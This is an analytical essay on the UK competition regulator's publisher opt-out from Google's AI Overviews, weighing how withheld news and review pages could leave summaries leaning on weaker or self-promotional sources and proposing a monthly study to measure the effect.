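The opt-out gives publishers something to bargain with, which was one of the CMA's aims. It could also make AI Overviews worse. Xu and colleagues found that more than half of the pages AI Overviews cite carry advertising, and the owners of those pages lose money when a summary replaces a visit. Newspapers that pay reporters therefore have a good reason to withhold their work. If they do, the summaries could rely more on companies that want to be included, such as those that rank themselves first in their own "best software" lists.

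Suppose that 20% of the usable pages on a subject are bad. If half of the good ones opt out and all the bad ones stay, the bad share rises to a third. If 90% of the good ones leave, it rises to 71%. (These figures are invented, and Google's filters should remove some of the bad pages before the model sees them.)

Opt-outs would do the most harm on subjects with few good pages. If each good publisher independently has a 50% chance of opting out, a subject with ten good pages will almost always keep at least two, enough to check one against the other. Half the time, a subject with only three will keep fewer than two. Opt-outs could therefore create data voids for AI Overviews on subjects where the web has none.

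The damage may be small in medicine, where government health services and many hospitals don't depend on advertising and want people to see their advice. It is likely to be larger for local news, product tests and investigations, which are expensive to produce and often exist in only one place. Other sites may rewrite these articles and let AI Overviews use their versions. The CMA forbids Google from getting around an opt-out by taking the publisher's content from elsewhere, but that probably doesn't cover an independent rewrite of the facts. AI Overviews could then cite the rewrite while the original article appears only in the ordinary results.

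Opting out also apparently prevents Google from using a page to check its summaries for errors, since the CMA describes grounding as both formulating and fact-checking a response. Google told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly remove material it had already added to its search models through fine-tuning. A summary could therefore still draw on something the model had learned from a newspaper, even after the newspaper opted out, without linking to it or checking whether it had since published a correction.

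None of this is a good reason to stop publishers from withholding their work. The work belongs to them, and if they couldn't withhold it, Google would have less reason to pay for it or send them readers. Google can limit the harm by choosing when to show AI Overviews. Withheld pages stay in the ordinary results, so Google can detect when most of the best-ranked pages for a search are unavailable to the model, and could then show only the links.

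Google will extend its opt-out controls for publishers to the rest of the world, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026). This makes it possible to measure their effect. Researchers could run a fixed set of searches every month and record which well-rated publishers disappear from the summaries, which pages replace them, and whether the claims become less accurate. They should include many searches about local news and product tests, because searches about celebrities and football scores alone might show no change.
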